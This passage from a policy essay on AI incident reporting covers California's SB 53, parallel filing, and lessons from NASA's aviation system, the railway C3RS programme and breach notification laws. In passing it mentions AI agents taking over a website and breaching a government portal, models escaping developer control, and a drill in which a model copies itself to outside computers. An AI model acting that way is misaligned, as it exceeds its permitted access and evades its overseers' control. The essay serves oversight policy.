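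The advantage of parallel filing is that a mistake at one office doesn't hide the report from the others. If a single entry point misroutes a report, the right authority may never see it. The forwarding office should therefore require each recipient to acknowledge the report, and phone any that hasn't done so within an hour in an emergency, or within a day otherwise.

Having many reporters is different from having many recipients. A study of collisions between wildlife and aircraft, which Wei and Heim cite, estimated that 91% of collisions reached the aviation regulator's database. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added detail to another 7%. An AI agency would similarly gain from hearing from victims, cloud companies and employees as well as developers, but it would gain much less from making Tessel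 fill in the same form for four different recipients.

The best arrangement for California, New York, Illinois and the AI Office for now is probably one form with one event number, which the developer's software sends to all four at once. Each authority would have its own copy, and Tessel would write only one report.

### When California accepts a federal report

SB 53, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, has an unusual rule that lets a developer meet California's incident reporting duty by following a federal standard instead. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document for this purpose if its incident reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and if it is intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer that declares it will follow the designated standard is treated as complying with the state's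 duty for as long as it meets that standard. If it falls short, it violates California law.

This lets California enforce a federal guidance document that the federal government might not enforce, and it spares developers a duplicate report. But the federal standard doesn't have to require any report to California. If Cal OES designated a standard that required reports only to the federal government, the office could lose most of its incident reports and have little to put in its annual report.

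Cal OES can avoid this because designating a federal standard is optional. Before designating one, it should get a written promise that the federal agency will forward each report within a day, with the original event number and filing time. It should also check regularly that the reports arrive. If the federal standard later becomes weaker than California's, Cal OES must withdraw the designation.

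Cal OES has little to designate yet because developers have no general federal duty to report incidents. Until that changes, the rule mainly gives it a reason to prepare the forwarding agreement.

### Across borders

An incident can involve a developer in one country and victims in another, as when OpenAI's agents took over a German website and breached an Australian government portal. SB 53 lists the bodies to which Cal OES may send incident reports, but the list doesn't mention foreign governments, and it's unclear whether "appropriate state agencies" includes those of other states.

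The simplest solution is to ask the developer for permission. A box on the form could let Tessel authorize Cal OES to share its report with named authorities abroad and in other states. Most developers would have little reason to refuse if they had to report the same event to those authorities anyway. If one refuses, Cal OES could still ask whether the developer has filed elsewhere and under which event number. In the ventilation case, Cal OES would have learned that there was a report in Europe and asked about Lyon.

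The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses a more formal method. A country generally needs a national system for reporting nuclear incidents before it can join the IAEA's international one. National authorities can then filter out purely local events and pass on those with lessons for other countries. Wei and Heim describe similar chains for pesticide poisonings, in which reports pass from local to state to national level.

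Filtering saves the international body from sorting thousands of minor reports, but it depends on each country recognizing what matters to others. That is harder for AI than for reactors, because agencies have little experience of which small failures come before large ones. For the first few years, AI authorities should share a short record of every serious event: the event number, the model version, what the model did, and whether the event is still happening. The full file, with its trade secrets and dangerous details, can stay with the authority that holds it until another authority has a reason to request it.

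Even rival governments might be able to share such a record. Zhang and colleagues find that official Chinese guidance and the American and European rules all address weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. One government could warn another that a model had escaped its developer's control without revealing how the developer built it. No channel for such warnings appears to exist yet, and governments would have to agree on one before the first emergency.

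### What NASA sends back to pilots

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too soon. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

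The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by paying NASA to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The system opened in April 1976 and has since received over 2.3 million reports. Reporting is voluntary and confidential, and NASA has no power to punish anyone. With certain exceptions, the FAA can't use the reports for enforcement.

NASA's analysts send alerts about urgent hazards to whoever can fix them, such as an airport or a manufacturer. They also publish anonymized reports in a public database and share some of the stories, in the reporters' own words, in a monthly newsletter. In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, roughly one for every 250 reports. The reporting system also contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans distracting activities during critical phases of flight.

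NASA admits that nobody can know how many accidents its Aviation Safety Reporting System has prevented. It also can't make anyone act on an alert. It issued 2,212 alerts between 2006 and 2015 and received 939 responses (42%) (NASA, 2016). Some recipients may have fixed the problem without replying, but NASA couldn't tell. An AI agency should ask every developer that gets a warning to reply that the fault doesn't affect its models, that it has fixed the fault, or that it is still checking.

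### Why the railways stayed out

In 2007 the Federal Railroad Administration began testing the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), a copy of the aviation system. NASA runs both. An employee reports a near miss, and NASA removes the names. A team from the railroad, its unions and the regulator then looks for the cause and suggests a fix. If the event meets certain conditions, the railroad can't discipline the employee for it.

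By August 2022, eight years after the pilot ended, only 23 of the nearly 800 US railroads had joined. Those railroads employed about 23% of eligible workers, according to GAO. But none of the seven largest freight railroads, which employed most of the industry's workers, took part.

GAO asked 14 railroads why they had stayed out:

| Reason | Railroads |
|---|---|
| They already had a similar internal system | 10 |
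| They disliked the limits on discipline | 6 |
| Reports came back too slowly | 5 |
| They doubted that reports would stay confidential | 5 |

The complaint about speed is fair. NASA waits at least 30 days before sending a report to the railroad's team, so that managers can't easily guess who wrote it. It screens every report within three to five days and alerts the railroad at once if it finds an urgent danger. The longer wait for other reports may be reasonable for a railroad, but frontier developers can release two new models in 30 days.

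Railroads that stayed out also heard little about the benefits of joining. NASA and the regulator shared success stories with participants but not with the wider industry, and some newsletters weren't publicly available. GAO concluded that better communication might have attracted more members. The aviation newsletter, by contrast, gets more than 1.5 million reads a year.

After a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023, all the largest freight railroads promised to join. Kelley (2025) reports that two of them started pilots and none joined fully. A working group set up to settle the terms ended at an impasse in March 2025, after two years. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Participating Railroads* page listed 21 participants in August 2026, including one pilot at a large freight railroad, Norfolk Southern.

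The regulator's own analysis found that accidents per million train miles fell by about 20% at participating railroads, compared with 3% at the others. This is weak evidence that the system caused the improvement, because railroads that volunteer for a safety programme may be improving for other reasons.

Joining a reporting program isn't enough, either. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) found that employees at one large railroad didn't trust the promised protections and often left details out of their reports. One site corrected outdated terminology that had caused a safety problem, but its team didn't propose the change at other sites, even though it thought they probably had the same problem.

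The railways are a closer comparison for frontier AI than aviation, because a few large companies dominate both industries, have their own internal systems, and can refuse to join. Wei and Heim add that AI developers compete fiercely over technical information and have almost no unions to negotiate protections for staff. A voluntary AI system would therefore be useful only if the largest developers joined, and the railways' record suggests they might promise to join after a disaster and then not do it. A bill introduced in Congress in February 2026 would require the largest railroads to take part for two years, according to *AAR Gives Railway Safety Act the Cold Shoulder*. Lawmakers could require the same of large frontier developers and keep the reports confidential.

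### Learning or punishment

NASA's reporting system works partly because pilots don't expect to lose their licence over a report. Many safety researchers conclude that a regulator should keep learning separate from punishment. Wei and Heim find that systems combining the two are rare, because a company that fears a fine will volunteer less. In one survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. The survey measured only stated intentions, but its result fits the railways' experience.

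The best evidence on the other side comes from data breaches. US states adopted breach notification laws at different times and with different provisions, so Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, could compare their effects on complaints of identity theft. For each state that adopted a provision, he built a "synthetic" state, a weighted mix of states without it that had followed a similar trend beforehand. The gap between the real and synthetic states after adoption is the estimated effect:

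| Provision | Change in identity-theft reports |
|---|---|
| Company must notify the state attorney general or a similar regulator | −9.6% |
| Company must notify by a fixed deadline | −9.3% |
| Company must notify credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Consumers can sue | −3.4% |
| Company must report stolen encrypted data if the thief could decrypt it | −11.5% |
| Company must give notice even if it considers the risk low | +4.9% |

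Wei and Heim write that notifying attorneys general reduces reports by 10.1%, but Kesari's published estimate is 9.6%, or about 11 fewer reports per 100,000 people. Wei and Heim suggest the duty to notify may deter companies from unsafe practices. That would favour accountability, since an attorney general can investigate and sue.

Kesari is more cautious and says his method can't identify the mechanism. Credit reporting agencies can't prosecute anyone, yet notifying them had almost as large an effect, so part of the benefit may come from giving the information to someone who knows what to do with it. The data also cover only about 20 years and only reported thefts. Frontier AI incidents, unlike identity thefts, are too rare for anyone to run the same study on them soon.

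The increase for low-risk breaches is weak evidence against reporting near misses, because breach laws require notices to customers, whereas a confidential near-miss report goes to a trained analyst. Customers may learn to ignore the notices, or may become more likely to report thefts.

Neither the aviation record nor Kesari's study justifies choosing only one aim. It is more useful to decide which events belong in which system, and the railways already have a workable way to do this. C3RS protects reports of events that caused no harm. It excludes events that injured someone, released hazardous material or involved a crime, as the Federal Railroad Administration's *About C3RS* page explains. Those go to the regulator in the ordinary way.

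An AI law could divide reports in a similar way. Developers would report harm and escapes from their own systems to an authority that can investigate and penalize them. Their engineers could report contained near misses to a separate body with no power to punish, which would remove names and publish lessons. Developers would still have to give the state their quarterly totals, so they couldn't use the protected channel to hide how often things went wrong.

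This division has drawbacks. Because there are only a few frontier developers, readers may guess which company an anonymous report came from. Small railroads had the same fear about their own reports. The separate body would also have to tell the state about an immediate danger, and engineers would need to know that beforehand. People will also argue about which reports qualify for protection. Some C3RS teams spent much of their meetings debating this instead of discussing what had gone wrong.

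California currently has the disadvantages of separating the office that receives reports from the one that enforces the law, without the main benefit. Like NASA, Cal OES can't punish those who report to it, but it can't promise developers that their reports won't reach the Attorney General. Developers therefore have little more reason to confide in Cal OES than in a regulator, and Cal OES lacks a regulator's power to compel answers.

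### Finding out whether the system works

An agency may go months without a serious report, so it can't wait for real incidents to test its procedures. Exercises and planted reports can reveal most faults earlier.

An unannounced exercise might begin at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, when a developer that has agreed to take part calls to report that one of its models is copying itself to outside computers. The duty officer has to call back the registered contact, find the official who can declare an emergency, and alert the Attorney General, New York and the AI Office. The organizers can make the exercise harder by sending that official on leave or by having the developer contradict its first account an hour later. They should make sure that people outside the exercise know it is a test before they shut anything down.

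Planted reports test how staff handle ordinary work, which is where the SEC and NHTSA failed. Someone outside the office writes a realistic report and records the correct decision in a sealed note. One report might hide an AI agent's use of a stolen password in a dull complaint about billing. Another might describe an event already on file under a different name. Staff handle the report like any other. The organizer steps in when they reach a decision or are about to contact someone outside the office. The agency then removes the report from its data so it doesn't distort the statistics.

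As with tests of a model, passing a few tests is weak evidence that an office handles reports reliably. An office that mishandles one report in five still has a 41% chance of passing four tests in a row. To rule out a 20% error rate with 95% confidence, it must pass 14 in a row, which takes just over a year at one test a month. A failure is more immediately useful, because the office can trace the report through its log and find the step that failed.

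The agency should also publish how long it takes to make a decision after receiving a report, and show separately how long the developer took to file. An average for closed cases can hide long delays in open ones. If the agency decides nine cases in five days each while a tenth has been open for 200 days, the average for closed cases is still five days. The agency should therefore publish the age of its oldest open case, along with the median time to decision and the share of decisions made within their time limits.

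Time targets can also encourage staff to close cases too soon. NHTSA could have met almost any deadline by deciding sooner not to investigate the airbags. Each year, an outside reviewer should reopen a random sample of closed cases and decide them again from the same evidence. The agency can then publish how often the reviewer disagreed, alongside how long its decisions took.
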